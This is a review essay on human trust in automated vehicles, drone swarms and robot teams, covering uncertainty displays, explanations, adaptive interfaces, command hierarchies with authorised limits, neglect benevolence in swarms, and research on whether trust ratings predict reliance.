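Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, describe a simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues on driving in poor visibility. Some drivers saw a row of seven bars that showed how able the car was to keep driving itself. Compared with drivers without the bars, they trusted the car less, took control faster when they had to, and spent less time looking at the road. They may have trusted the bars to show when they needed to look up, in which case some of their trust had moved from the car to the display. In a later study by Kunze and colleagues, drivers with continuous feedback on the car's performance also trusted the car less in poor visibility, but paid more attention to the road.

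The format of an uncertainty display matters. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in reliability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, while the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks about fivefold. The error rate does fall to a fifth, from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. They suggest using ranges or pictures instead of single probabilities, though they admit the research on this is unclear.

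Displaying the automation's confidence does not always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), people used automated advice to choose vehicles for missions. Greater transparency made them more accurate in deciding when to follow the advice, but information about the automation's confidence in each recommendation did not.

An uncertainty display also needs a trustworthy figure to show, and for a new vehicle there may not be one. Walker and colleagues asked three engineers to rate how reliably the car they were developing would handle nine urban situations. Sixty-two people who had never used an automated vehicle then rode through the same situations in a simulator, which paused before each one so they could rate how sure they were that the car would cope. Their confidence was lower than the engineers' ratings in three situations,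 higher in two and not significantly different in four. A display based on the engineers' ratings might close those gaps, but it would calibrate drivers' confidence to the opinions of three engineers.

### Explanations, voices and apologies

A car can explain a manoeuvre before or after making it. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) had 32 people ride in a simulator under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation beforehand with the option to approve or refuse the action. Explanations before the action were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but made no difference to anxiety or workload. Du and colleagues had expected early explanations to do better because they prepare the driver for the manoeuvre. The experiment measured how much people trusted the car, but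 not whether the car's driving deserved that trust, and an explanation can prepare a driver for a bad manoeuvre as well as a good one.

The content of an explanation can matter as much as its timing. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which all the messages came before the car acted. Drivers drove least safely with messages that described only the car's action, such as "The car is braking". They felt best about messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", but drove most safely with both. *Information vs situation* (2025), which also describes the experiment, notes that the combination increased negative feelings.

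Perceived risk can reverse the effect of an explanation on trust. *Information vs situation* also describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which trust was highest with no explanation and lowest with the fullest one when people thought a driving situation was risky. When the situation seemed safe, the order was reversed.

Human-like cues, such as a voice, may add to trust without adding information. Du and colleagues cite a study by Forster and colleagues in which people rated an interface that explained the car's next action aloud higher for trust, usability and human-likeness than interfaces that explained nothing. Because the spoken interface also gave more information, the comparison can't show what the voice contributed. If the fourth drone announced its reports in a calm human voice, 40% of them would still be wrong. A supervisor who trusted the drone more because of its voice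 would have trust that matched its reliability less well, unless they had trusted it too little before.

After an error, an interface can apologise or explain. An explanation such as "Low sun: shadows may look like vehicles until 10:00" helps the supervisor predict the next error because it shows when and for how long to be wary. An apology such as "Sorry, that was a rock" only admits the mistake. Du and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations of errors promoted trust and made people less likely to abandon the automation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, explanations given after takeover requests improved people's sense that they understood the system but did not significantly raise trust. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, found more broadly that explanations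 improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. An explanation that helps people understand a weakness in the system can still be useful if trust does not rise.

Tests of repair messages need a comparison group that gets no message, because trust often recovers on its own after a fault, as it did in the dairy. It may also be better to start managing trust before deployment. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes measuring operators' trust at that stage with a short questionnaire and explaining how the robots make decisions, so that operators don't begin with far too much or too little trust.

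### Interfaces that respond to the operator

All the displays so far show the same thing to an operator who trusts too much and one who trusts too little. Okamura and Yamada tried to detect which was which. They used three probabilities: P(auto), the chance that the drone inspects a spot correctly; P(man), the chance that the person does; and P(trust), the person's estimate of P(auto). They then defined:

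Overtrust: P(trust) > P(man) and P(man) > P(auto)

Undertrust: P(trust) < P(man) and P(man) < P(auto)

Nobody can observe P(trust) directly, so Okamura and Yamada inferred it from people's choices. Someone who chooses the drone presumably expects it to do better than they would. If the drone in fact does worse, that choice counts as overtrust.

Seventy people each inspected 24 spots, and chose at each one whether to use the drone's automatic inspection or look for themselves. The weather changed after every eight spots. The drone was right 88% of the time in clear weather and 50% in a storm. In a separate test, people inspecting by eye were right 83% of the time in clear weather and 79% in a storm. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. Half of the groups also received a prompt, "This choice might not be a good idea", when they made the worse choice at least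 twice within three spots.

| Share of spots inspected by eye | Clear | Storm | Clear again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator only | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Indicator and prompts | 19% | 50% | 22% |

Without prompts, people barely reacted to the storm, although the indicator showed the drop in reliability. With prompts, they inspected far more spots themselves. The other groups, who began in a storm, adjusted significantly to the first clear spell only if they had prompts, but adjusted to the second storm either way. Each group had only 14 to 21 people. Even with prompts, people could have done much better by inspecting more spots by eye. At the average success rates, the 28% of spots inspected by eye in the storm without prompts implies that about 58% of all spots were inspected correctly, and the 50% with prompts implies about 65%. Inspecting every spot by eye would have given 79%.

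The argument is weakest where it infers trust from behaviour. Suppose someone rates the drone at 45% in the storm and their own eyesight at 40%, so they choose the drone. The method records this as overtrust, but they slightly underestimate the drone and choose it because they have too little confidence in their own eyesight. The prompt would still improve their choice, but perhaps only because they follow the on-screen suggestion.

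A similar idea failed in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, where people whose trust was inappropriate received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make them more accurate in using the automated advice, but greater transparency did. Unlike this general feedback, Okamura and Yamada's prompt implied the better answer, because it questioned a particular choice between two options.

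*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) varied the amount of detail on the screen. Participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen, after a robot had scouted each one and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. If p is the chance of gunmen, light armour takes 3 + 20p seconds on average, which is less than 7 only when p is below 0.2. So a participant should follow a recommendation of light armour only if the building is more than 80% likely to be free of gunmen.

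The least detailed screen showed the robot's finding and its recommendation. The second added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed, and a third gave more detail still. The software chose among them by estimating whether the participant's trust and workload were high or low. It inferred trust from whether the participant agreed with the robot, and workload from how long they took to respond.

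In a simplified example of the trust estimate, with invented figures, a person with high trust agrees with 90% of recommendations and a person with low trust with 60%. If the two states start out equally likely, one agreement raises the probability of high trust to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 0.60. One disagreement lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 0.20. The full model also allows trust to change with the robot's last success or failure and with the amount of detail on the screen. Akash and colleagues compared three ways of adjusting the detail with an aid that did not adapt, and concluded that adjusting it can improve how well the person and machine perform together.

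Holding back detail is meant to limit workload. Mercado and colleagues found that extra detail did not increase workload, but supervisors may have little capacity to spare. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulated surveillance mission in which one operator controlled four vehicles and had a workload above the acceptable limit for most of the mission. Akash and colleagues assume, however, that agreement depends only on trust and response time only on workload. Their software would therefore classify a hurried supervisor who accepts reports without trusting them as having high trust.

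### Persuasive interfaces

If an interface can shape trust, it can also raise trust in a machine beyond what its performance justifies. In the *Information vs situation* experiment, 206 people considered the same two driving scenarios with either a minimal or a detailed interface. The amount of information significantly affected their trust in the car and their comfort, although the car behaved the same way for everyone. Even in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, trust in the agent's recommendations rose while the agent kept making three errors in every eight missions.

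People who hold the interface view can accept all of this, because they claim that trust depends on what the operator can see, and a misleading display will lead to misplaced trust. Mercado's acceptance rates also suggest a way to tell whether an interface informs or persuades. An interface that merely persuades should make people accept more wrong plans as well as more right ones. In that experiment people rejected many more of the wrong plans, so the higher trust came with better judgement of individual recommendations. Real interfaces may do some of both, and Tatasciore and colleagues note that greater transparency can make people both more accurate and more inclined to agree.

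Lower trust can also be a good sign. Drivers who had Helldin's seven-bar display rated their trust lower but took control faster, so a company that judged its displays by trust ratings alone would have dropped it.

Even an accurate interface can show only what the vehicle's software has detected. If the fourth drone's software classifies a boulder as a car with 95% confidence, the screen will correctly show the drone's goal, its reasons and that confidence level, but the classification will still be wrong.

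## The view that trust depends on how the machines work together

If a drone passes a false label to its neighbours, the software that divides up the search may act on it before the supervisor looks at the screen. On this view, a supervisor who depends on a collaborative system also depends on unwatched exchanges between machines, so calibrated trust has to account for how well those exchanges work.

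Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015) generalise the idea in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*. They locate trust in the interaction between two parties, either of which may be a person or a machine, and describe a mixed team as a network whose links are these interactions. The supervisor's screen is then only one link among many. They also hold that a person can properly trust a machine only if the machine has its own concept of trust, and that otherwise the person merely has confidence in its performance. The argument about links doesn't depend on this claim. Under Lee and See's definition, a supervisor can trust a machine that has no concept of trust, such as a radio relay.

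### One report and four drones

Suppose drone 1 detects a car beside a barn and sends the label and position to drone 2, which flies over and confirms it. A planner, the software that divides up the search, then sends drone 3 to watch the car. The map shows a confirmed car and drone 3's new route, but each of these steps can fail.

| Step | A possible failure | What the supervisor sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
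| Drone 1 detects a car | It attaches a position that is 30 seconds old | A car in the wrong place |
| Drone 2 confirms the car | It repeats drone 1's label without checking | A car "confirmed by two drones" |
| The planner reassigns drone 3 | Drones 3 and 4 have swapped fields, but the planner has no record of it | A field marked as being searched after its drone has left |
| The screen shows the result | Drone 3 lost contact before the order arrived | A new route that drone 3 is not flying |

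The swap between drones 3 and 4 is a case of conflicting world models, which are the machines' internal pictures of their surroundings and tasks. Authority can also be unclear. If drone 2 can call drone 3 for help while the planner is sending drone 3 elsewhere, drone 3 needs a rule for which instruction to follow. Without one, it may turn back and forth, and the supervisor will probably blame drone 3.

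The false confirmation is the hardest of these failures to notice, because the screen shows "confirmed by two drones" whether or not the drones judged independently. Suppose each drone mistakes one boulder in 20 for a car. If the drones judge independently, both will be wrong about one boulder in 400. If drone 2 always repeats drone 1's label, both will be wrong about one in 20. Even if drone 2 repeats the label only a tenth of the time, both will be wrong about one boulder in 138 (0.1 × 1/20 + 0.9 × 1/400 = 0.00725), nearly three times the rate for independent drones.

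Someone who thinks trust follows behaviour could reply that the supervisor should treat the group as a single machine and count its successes. This works as long as the links work as they did before. If a hill blocks the radio, several drones may get worse at once, and the supervisor could not predict this from a record made on open ground. Someone who holds the interface view could reply that the screen should show the age of each message and mark copied labels. That would help with four drones, which form only six pairs, but less with forty, which form 780.

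A harder objection is that operators can depend on a link without trusting it. A supervisor who has never heard of the relay has no attitude towards it, but still suffers when it fails. The argument therefore shows that operators have reason to consider the links, but experiments are needed to find out whether they form any separate trust in them.

### Gillespie's hierarchy and authorised power

Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, asks what would justify a person in trusting such a team and taking responsibility for its actions. The team has one human leader and at least one machine, and tasks move between them as conditions change. Gillespie wants every decision to be traceable, in any later inquiry, to an identifiable person or role, but finds that machine learning makes this harder in three places.

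Learning can cause trouble in the interface, the task planner and the subsystems, such as the drones themselves. An interface that adapts to a leader's habits may leave out information that the leader needs in order to accept responsibility. For example, it might stop showing battery warnings because the leader usually dismisses them. The task planner, rather than the leader, now chooses which machine does which job, and a planner that learns may change the allocation for reasons the leader can't foresee. A drone that learns may change its behaviour without the planner having any record of the change, so that the planner requests one action and gets another. Planner and drone then both try to correct the problem, and without close feedback they are likely to make it worse.

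Gillespie's remedy is a hierarchy of nodes, taken from an existing architecture for unmanned vehicles that is structured like a military command. A node is a person, a machine or both, and it interprets sensor data, keeps a world model, makes plans and carries out tasks. The human leader is at level 1 and the interface at level 2. A task manager at level 3 has an overview of all the work, each node at level 4 manages one task, and level 5 holds the resources, which in the search would be the drones. Each node reports to only one node on the level above. Nodes on the same level share a database, which should reduce conflicts between their world models.

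Every node also has an authorised power, the range of actions it may take without its superior's approval. When a node receives a task, it predicts the consequences of several plans, ranks the plans and checks the best one against its authorised power. The node acts if the plan is within those limits and tries another if it isn't. If no plan is acceptable, the node goes into a safe mode and informs its superior, which may pass the problem further up until it reaches the leader. In one version of the design, machine learning can contribute to every part of a node except this final check, so a learned choice still has to pass a fixed test.

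Such limits could justify trust in a link that the supervisor can't inspect. Suppose drone 3 may leave its field for up to ten minutes in response to another drone's report, but may never leave the search area or fly below 60 metres. A false report of a car could then waste ten minutes of drone 3's time, but it couldn't make the drone descend onto a road. The supervisor knows the limits of what a false report can make drone 3 do, even without knowing how often such reports occur. In Lee and See's terms, this trust rests more on process, or how the system works, than on its past performance.

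The limits govern what nodes do, however, but not whether their reports are true. Drone 2 acts within its authority when it wrongly confirms that the boulder is a car, and the supervisor may then send a rescue crew to it. Limits that are sensible for each drone may also be inadequate for the group, since all four could leave their fields for the same ten minutes. Gillespie gives the next level up the job of managing how nodes depend on each other, so the planner would need its own limit on how many drones can leave at once. The paper also considers letting task nodes exchange resources with each other. This would save the planner work, but the planner might have no record of the exchange, which is how it lost track of drones 3 and 4 in the example.

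The design also depends on nodes referring the right problems upwards. If forty drones each refer one problem an hour to the supervisor, one arrives every 90 seconds on average. Gillespie warns that false alarms must be rare if the leader is to keep trusting the system, which fits the broad harm that false alarms did in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. (Requests for human help raise further questions about handover.)

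Gillespie applies the architecture on paper to a care robot and a planetary rover, among other cases. If the leader still distrusts a node after seeing the options it considered, the leader can narrow its authorised power so that the node refers more of its actions upwards. This seems sensible, but Gillespie does not test whether operators trust a team more, or more accurately, when its nodes have such limits.

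### Giving tasks to the machine that others trust

A planner could also consider how far the machines can depend on one another. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, propose giving each member of a team a trust score that rises and falls during a mission. The score combines capability (whether the member can do the job and is free to do it), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the mission's legal and ethical limits, and how it balances its own goals against the team's). If the most suitable member for a task has a low score, it may be better to choose the next most suitable. In the search, drone 4 might be a minute away from a possible casualty and drone 1 three minutes away, but the planner could still send drone 1 because it is right more often.

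Baber and colleagues explored the idea in a simulation of four software agents in a maze. A red square was a token for one agent to collect but a trap for some of the others, which stayed stuck until a teammate changed the square's colour. A message reporting a red square would therefore mislead an agent unless someone translated it, even if the message was accurate and arrived on time. On each turn, an agent could either move or send a message, so an agent pursuing its own goal might keep moving and leave the others without information they needed.

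The combined trust score went up and down over the mission, as it should under the proposal's assumptions. No people took part, so the simulation can't show whether a supervisor would agree with the scores or trust a team that used them. Baber and colleagues use "trust" for something closer to one machine's estimate of another's trustworthiness. A bad link could also distort this estimate. If drone 1's reports often arrive late because of a weak radio, a planner that scores it on those reports will give it less work, and the supervisor may conclude that its camera is poor.

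### Why swarms are harder

A robot swarm is a group, often large, of relatively simple robots that coordinate by following local rules, such as staying close to their neighbours and heading the same way. The swarm may have no planner whose reasons the supervisor could ask for, and one robot's behaviour may make sense only if the supervisor knows what its neighbours did a moment earlier.

Suppose four drones fly side by side and receive an order to head north, but each misjudges north by 30 degrees. Every two seconds, each drone averages its own heading with those of the drones next to it. The table gives the error in degrees, with errors to the right shown as positive.

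| Drone | When the order arrives | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +30 | 0 | +5 |
| 2 | −30 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | +30 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | −30 | 0 | −5 |

The spread of headings shrinks from 60 degrees to 20 and then to 10. Drone 1 is flying due north after one round, but then turns away from north because its neighbour was off course. Nothing in drone 1 has failed, and the supervisor could not explain the turn from drone 1's log alone. If the supervisor sees disorder in the first two seconds and repeats the command, each drone misjudges north again and the spread may return to 60 degrees.

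A robot swarm may do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while after giving an order, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. By contrast, a robot that works independently is usually assumed to do worse the longer its operator neglects it. *Neglect Benevolence in human control of robotic swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which the robots' next state is a weighted sum of their present states and the operator's input. It also gives an algorithm for finding the best time to intervene, because people have limited ability to judge it.

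In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested how people handle such a swarm. Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots through three searches, with 40 targets per search. They could stop the robots, give them a heading, or make them space themselves out without drifting apart. Each robot received the heading with a random error, then averaged it with its neighbours' headings. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few targets.

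One search had no delay. In another, orders took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the map was 10 seconds out of date, so people waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order. The third had the same delays, but the map also showed each robot's predicted position. Higher connectivity figures below mean the swarm held together better.

| Search | Targets found | Orders given | Connectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
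| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

People gave fewer orders when there was a delay, and their swarms held together better, as neglect benevolence predicts, because the robots had longer to agree on a heading. But people also found fewer targets with the delay, so the better connected swarm did not make up for the outdated map. With the prediction, they found nearly as many as with no delay, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment measured performance, not trust, but it suggests that intervening is a poor sign of distrust in a swarm, since someone who trusts the robots completely may still interrupt them too early.

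Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to approximate the best moment to intervene in a swarm that is changing shape, and that displays that show the robots' progress towards agreement can help. Such a display need not show every robot. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) found that people predicted a swarm's future state as accurately from its average position and an ellipse around it as from full information.

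However, a summary of that kind could hide a split in the swarm. In the user study from *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), a simulated swarm broke into smaller groups when the robots' tendency to stay together was weak. An ellipse drawn around two separate groups would cover the empty ground between them, and the average position might lie where there were no robots. Participants performed better and had a lower workload when they gave high-level commands than when they steered directly, but they suggested adding a way to override those commands, which would help when a swarm splits.

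Individual robots are harder to keep track of when their number rises sharply. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants were asked what colour it had been. Adding or removing two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but people were less accurate when the number rose by eight or more than when it stayed the same. A real system could flag a missing drone automatically, so the task mainly tests how much of a swarm a person can keep track of. Robots that decide among themselves when to join or leave can also change how well the supervisor can follow them.

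### Cars that share their braking

Cars can exchange data too. A car with ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car in front with its own sensors. With the cooperative version, the car in front also transmits its position, speed and braking, so the car behind can brake sooner and therefore follow more closely.

Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres a second, 18 metres apart, and the front car brakes to a stop. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the speed multiplied by the second car's delay in braking. A delay of 0.1 seconds uses up 3 metres, and half a second uses up 15. One second would need 30 metres, so the cars would collide. A driver who takes a second to react can't prevent a collision if the message between the cars fails, although the car's own sensors might. At this distance the driver depends on the link, or on whatever backs it up, much as the drone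 supervisor depends on the relay.

Drivers see brake lights and feel their own car slow down, but a connected car may also brake for something behind a lorry or round a corner, for no reason the driver can see. Some of the pods in the *Driving Style* experiment behaved rather like this, and riders' trust in them did not differ significantly from trust in the more cautious pods. That small experiment measured trust in the pods, not in a link between them, so it can't show how drivers would respond to a link that sent false braking data or stopped working.

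### Trust in the group and trust in the links

Studies of drone swarms have a similar limitation. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023), 120 people directed a simulated swarm and decided whether its images showed casualties. To vary image quality, the study gave one group only low-resolution images and let the other request better ones, which a spare drone collected. People who could request better images trusted the swarm more and had a higher workload, but did not correctly identify significantly more casualties. The questionnaire asked about trust in the swarm as a whole, so the higher ratings could reflect the images, the drones' response to requests or the coordination behind it, and the links between drones may have had no effect on trust.

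Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six drone operators for *Trustworthy UAV relationships*. The operators had little trust that a swarm could function as a unit, and worried about what the other drones would do if one failed. One would have been very concerned to hear that the drones had a system for avoiding collisions in the air, because it is hard to be sure such a system will detect another aircraft and respond in time. The same operator imagined all the drones dropping to the ground because a crewed aircraft seemed to be approaching, and said this would be "really disconcerting" to anyone who didn't know the procedure. These doubts are about coordination rather than any one drone, but none of the operators had flown a swarm, so they were imagining how one would behave.

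In *Seriously, what did one robot say to the other?*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bock (2023) had two robots pass information to each other silently, in beeps or in ordinary language. People trusted the robots less and felt more excluded when the robots beeped than in either of the other conditions. The greater trust in silent robots than in beeping ones does not fit the expectation that people are wary of exchanges they can't observe. Here too the ratings concerned the robots, and the experiment varied how the exchange sounded, not how reliable it was.

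An experimenter could test whether operators trust the links between drones separately from the drones themselves by keeping each drone's accuracy constant, corrupting a known share of the messages between them, and asking operators to rate the drones and the links individually. Mercado and colleagues' participants rated an agent's analysis and its recommendations differently, so operators may also be able to distinguish drones from links, provided they have been told the links exist.

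## The view that trust is the wrong thing to aim at

Asking operators to rate their trust in drones and links separately is worthwhile only if the ratings help designers predict or improve what operators do. Some researchers doubt that the ratings help. On this view, designers should try directly to improve operators' actions and how well people and machines perform together, and treat trust as at most one influence among several.

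Suppose a designer is choosing between two screens for the supervisor of the four survey drones. With the first screen, supervisors rate their trust in the fourth drone at 60 out of 100, which matches its record of 60%, but they accept 30 of its 40 wrong reports. With the second, they rate their trust at 80 but accept only 15 of the wrong reports, and as many of the right ones as with the first. The first screen produces better calibrated trust, but most people would choose the second because fewer rescue crews would go out to boulders.

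Actions are also easy to record, since software can log every acceptance and rejection without interrupting anyone. Measuring joint performance can expose problems that measuring the machine's reliability alone does not. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that people working with an automated aid are often less accurate than the aid would be alone, because they fail to recognise correct advice.

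A better design does not always change trust. In the experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people with a more transparent display reached correct decisions in about a quarter less time and reported a lower workload, but their trust in the automation was no different.

### Is trust only a label?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made the more basic objection that human factors researchers treat everyday ideas about the mind as scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency to stop checking automation that usually works. They made three charges against such ideas.

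The first criticism is that concepts such as complacency rename an event without explaining it. Suppose a supervisor overlooks a failed camera and investigators blame complacency. If their only evidence of complacency is that the supervisor overlooked the camera, they haven't explained why it happened. A more useful account would break complacency down into things investigators can measure, such as how often the supervisor looked at the drone's status and how many other alerts arrived in the same minute.

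The second charge is that no observation can prove these ideas wrong. If supervisors who trust a drone check it less, that confirms the theory, but if they check it just as often, someone can always say that they trusted it less than they admitted. The third is that people stretch the ideas to situations they were never meant to cover, as when a term from laboratory work on watching gauges becomes the explanation for an air crash. Dekker and Hollnagel want researchers to pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance. In a separate paper, *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker argues that explanations based on the inner workings or failings of operators may fit badly with recent accidents in otherwise very safe systems.

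Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending three of these concepts: trust, mental workload and situation awareness. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance but help to predict it, and rejected the claim that the concepts can't be falsified.

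Whether trust is only a label for behaviour depends on how researchers measure it. If people rate their trust first and researchers then record what they do, their ratings may not match their behaviour, so trust is more than another name for the behaviour. But if researchers infer trust from behaviour, as Okamura and Yamada did when they treated choosing the drone as a sign of trust, trust can't explain the choice. Patton lists several studies that use dependence to measure trust.

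The objection that trust can't be falsified is weaker. If trust leads to dependence, people who trust automation more should depend on it more, other things being equal, and researchers can check whether they do.

### Do trusting people depend on automation more?

Wickens, who had defended trust in 2008, later helped to check. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found that the average across people was low. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, gives detailed figures. It draws on 14 articles that measured trust with questionnaires and dependence by what people did. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust and dependence rose in perfect step from person to person, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The average was 0.15, which implies that differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of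 the differences in dependence. (The dissertation's discussion gives the average as 0.13.)

Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and both extremes come from the simulated dairy. The lowest is from Lee and Moray's study of 18 people, and the highest is from a Muir and Moray experiment with six. Muir and Moray's other figure, also for six people, is −0.16. Samples of six can produce almost any correlation, so these figures are little evidence about the dairy, but the correlations in the larger studies were mostly weak too.

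Trust was more closely related to monitoring, with an average correlation of −0.31 between people's trust and how much they looked at the automation. Patton suggests that eye movements may therefore be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the evidence for this is thin, since the average comes from only three correlations in two experiments with 41 people in total.

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that changed how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. If a repair to the fourth drone raised trust in it by 20 points, supervisors might accept only 10% more of its reports. The comparison is rough because trust points and percentages of reports are different units, but a designer who used trust ratings to predict behaviour would overestimate the change.

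In other experiments, dependence changed without a change in trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants gave an answer, saw the automation's recommendation, then gave a final answer. Over 300 trials, the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. When the automation disagreed with them, people in the first group became more likely to switch to its answer over time, and people in the second group became less likely to. The change within each group was small and not statistically significant, but the two trends differed significantly from each other. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group.

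Holland and colleagues suspected that participants needed feedback on their own performance. The experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) gave them this feedback immediately, but their trust still did not follow the automation's reliability. Trust fell in both groups, including the one whose automation was improving.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found a similar gap between trust and use among 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, they managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how long they used it.

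The type of task did predict whether aviators chose to hand it to the automation. They did so in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, but only 25 of 68 for communications and 24 of 68 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept an on-screen prompt to use automation when their workload was high. Their scores rose by about one point for every additional 10% of the time they used the automation. With 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Use did not depend on the automation's reliability either, so the aviators may not have noticed the difference between 70% and 90% reliability in five minutes.

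### What else drives dependence

A heavier workload can lower people's trust in automation while making them depend on it more. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes two effects of making a task harder. People who find it difficult may rely on the automation even when they would do better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compared to clinging to a concrete life preserver. But the automation also makes more visible errors, which lowers trust and may reduce dependence. Lower trust doesn't always lead to closer monitoring, either. In a study by Karpinsky and colleagues that Patton reviews, people with a higher workload trusted the automation less but also spent less time looking at it, presumably because they were too busy.

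Patton's own experiments suggest that how hard a task feels matters too. In one, participants identified hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a later experiment with the same task, perceived workload influenced the use of automation, as did changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

Orders can override trust. If a search commander tells the supervisor to send a crew to every reported car, a supervisor who thinks the fourth drone is useless will accept as many of its reports as one who thinks highly of it. Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide and when they can't tell how much the automation is helping. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley concluded in 1997 that interactions between such influences, along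 with large differences between people, make the use of automation hard to predict.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Trust may still affect each person even when the correlation across people is low. The invented figures below are for three supervisors who work with the same drone on a clear day and a hazy one.

| Supervisor | Trust, clear day | Reports accepted, clear day | Trust, hazy day | Reports accepted, hazy day |
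| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 60% | 70 | 40% |
| B | 70 | 90% | 50 | 70% |
| C | 50 | 60% | 30 | 40% |

On either day, the correlation between trust and acceptance across the three supervisors is zero. A trusts the drone most but has time to check its reports, B is overworked and accepts nearly everything, and C gives low ratings to most machines. When the haze comes in, each of them trusts the drone 20 points less and accepts 20 percentage points fewer reports. A manager would therefore learn nothing from the trust ratings about which supervisor depends most on the drone, but would learn a good deal about whether a particular supervisor was about to accept more or fewer reports.

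In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had forty people take two drives in an automated car in a driving simulator, during which they could watch videos. The first drive was in sunshine. On the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly, and participants believed that half of their pay depended on their driving.

| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
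| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

When the drive became riskier, people on average trusted the car less, took over more often and watched the road more. Trust researchers would expect this, but the rain and the swerving could have made people take over even if their trust had not fallen. To attribute the change in behaviour to trust, researchers have to separate its effect from that of the situation.

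### Trust as a step between reliability and reliance

Mediation analysis tries to estimate how much of reliability's effect on reliance comes through trust. Suppose improving a swarm's reliability makes supervisors follow 20 percentage points more of its recommendations. The improvement also raises their trust by 10 points and, at any given level of reliability, each extra point of trust goes with 1.2 percentage points more reliance. Trust then accounts for 12 of the 20 points (10 × 1.2) and partly mediates the effect of reliability. The other 8 points come from something other than trust. If trust made no difference to reliance at a given level of reliability, it would account for none of the 20.

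Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether a machine's reliability affects people's reliance on it through trust. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, tested this with 32 people who supervised a simulated swarm of drones looking for targets. The swarm recommended whether to collect each possible target, and the experimenters varied how reliable these recommendations were. Changes in trust within each person accounted for a significant part of the effect of reliability on reliance. Hussein and colleagues conclude that trust helps to predict how much people will rely on a machine, and so is more than a by-product of working with it.

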